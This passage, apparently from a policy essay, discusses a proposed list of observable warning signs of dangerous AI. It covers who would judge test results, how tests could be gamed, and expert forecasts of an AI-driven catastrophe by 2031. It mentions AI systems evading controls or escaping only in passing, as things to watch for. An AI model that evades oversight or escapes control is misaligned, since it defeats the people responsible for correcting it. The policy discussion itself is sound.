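These entries are only suggestions, and a list would be useful only if people on both sides accepted it. They would also have to agree on who judges the results, since anyone who has seen the list could try to produce the result they want. A company could arrange for friendly testers to fail, and a campaign group could present a minor evasion as an escape.

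The observations have to be ones that could arrive in time. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The panel gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. A government that waited for a warning of that size before taking precautions would probably still be waiting in 2031, whether or not the danger was real. The list therefore also needs a date on which the government will decide with whatever evidence it has.
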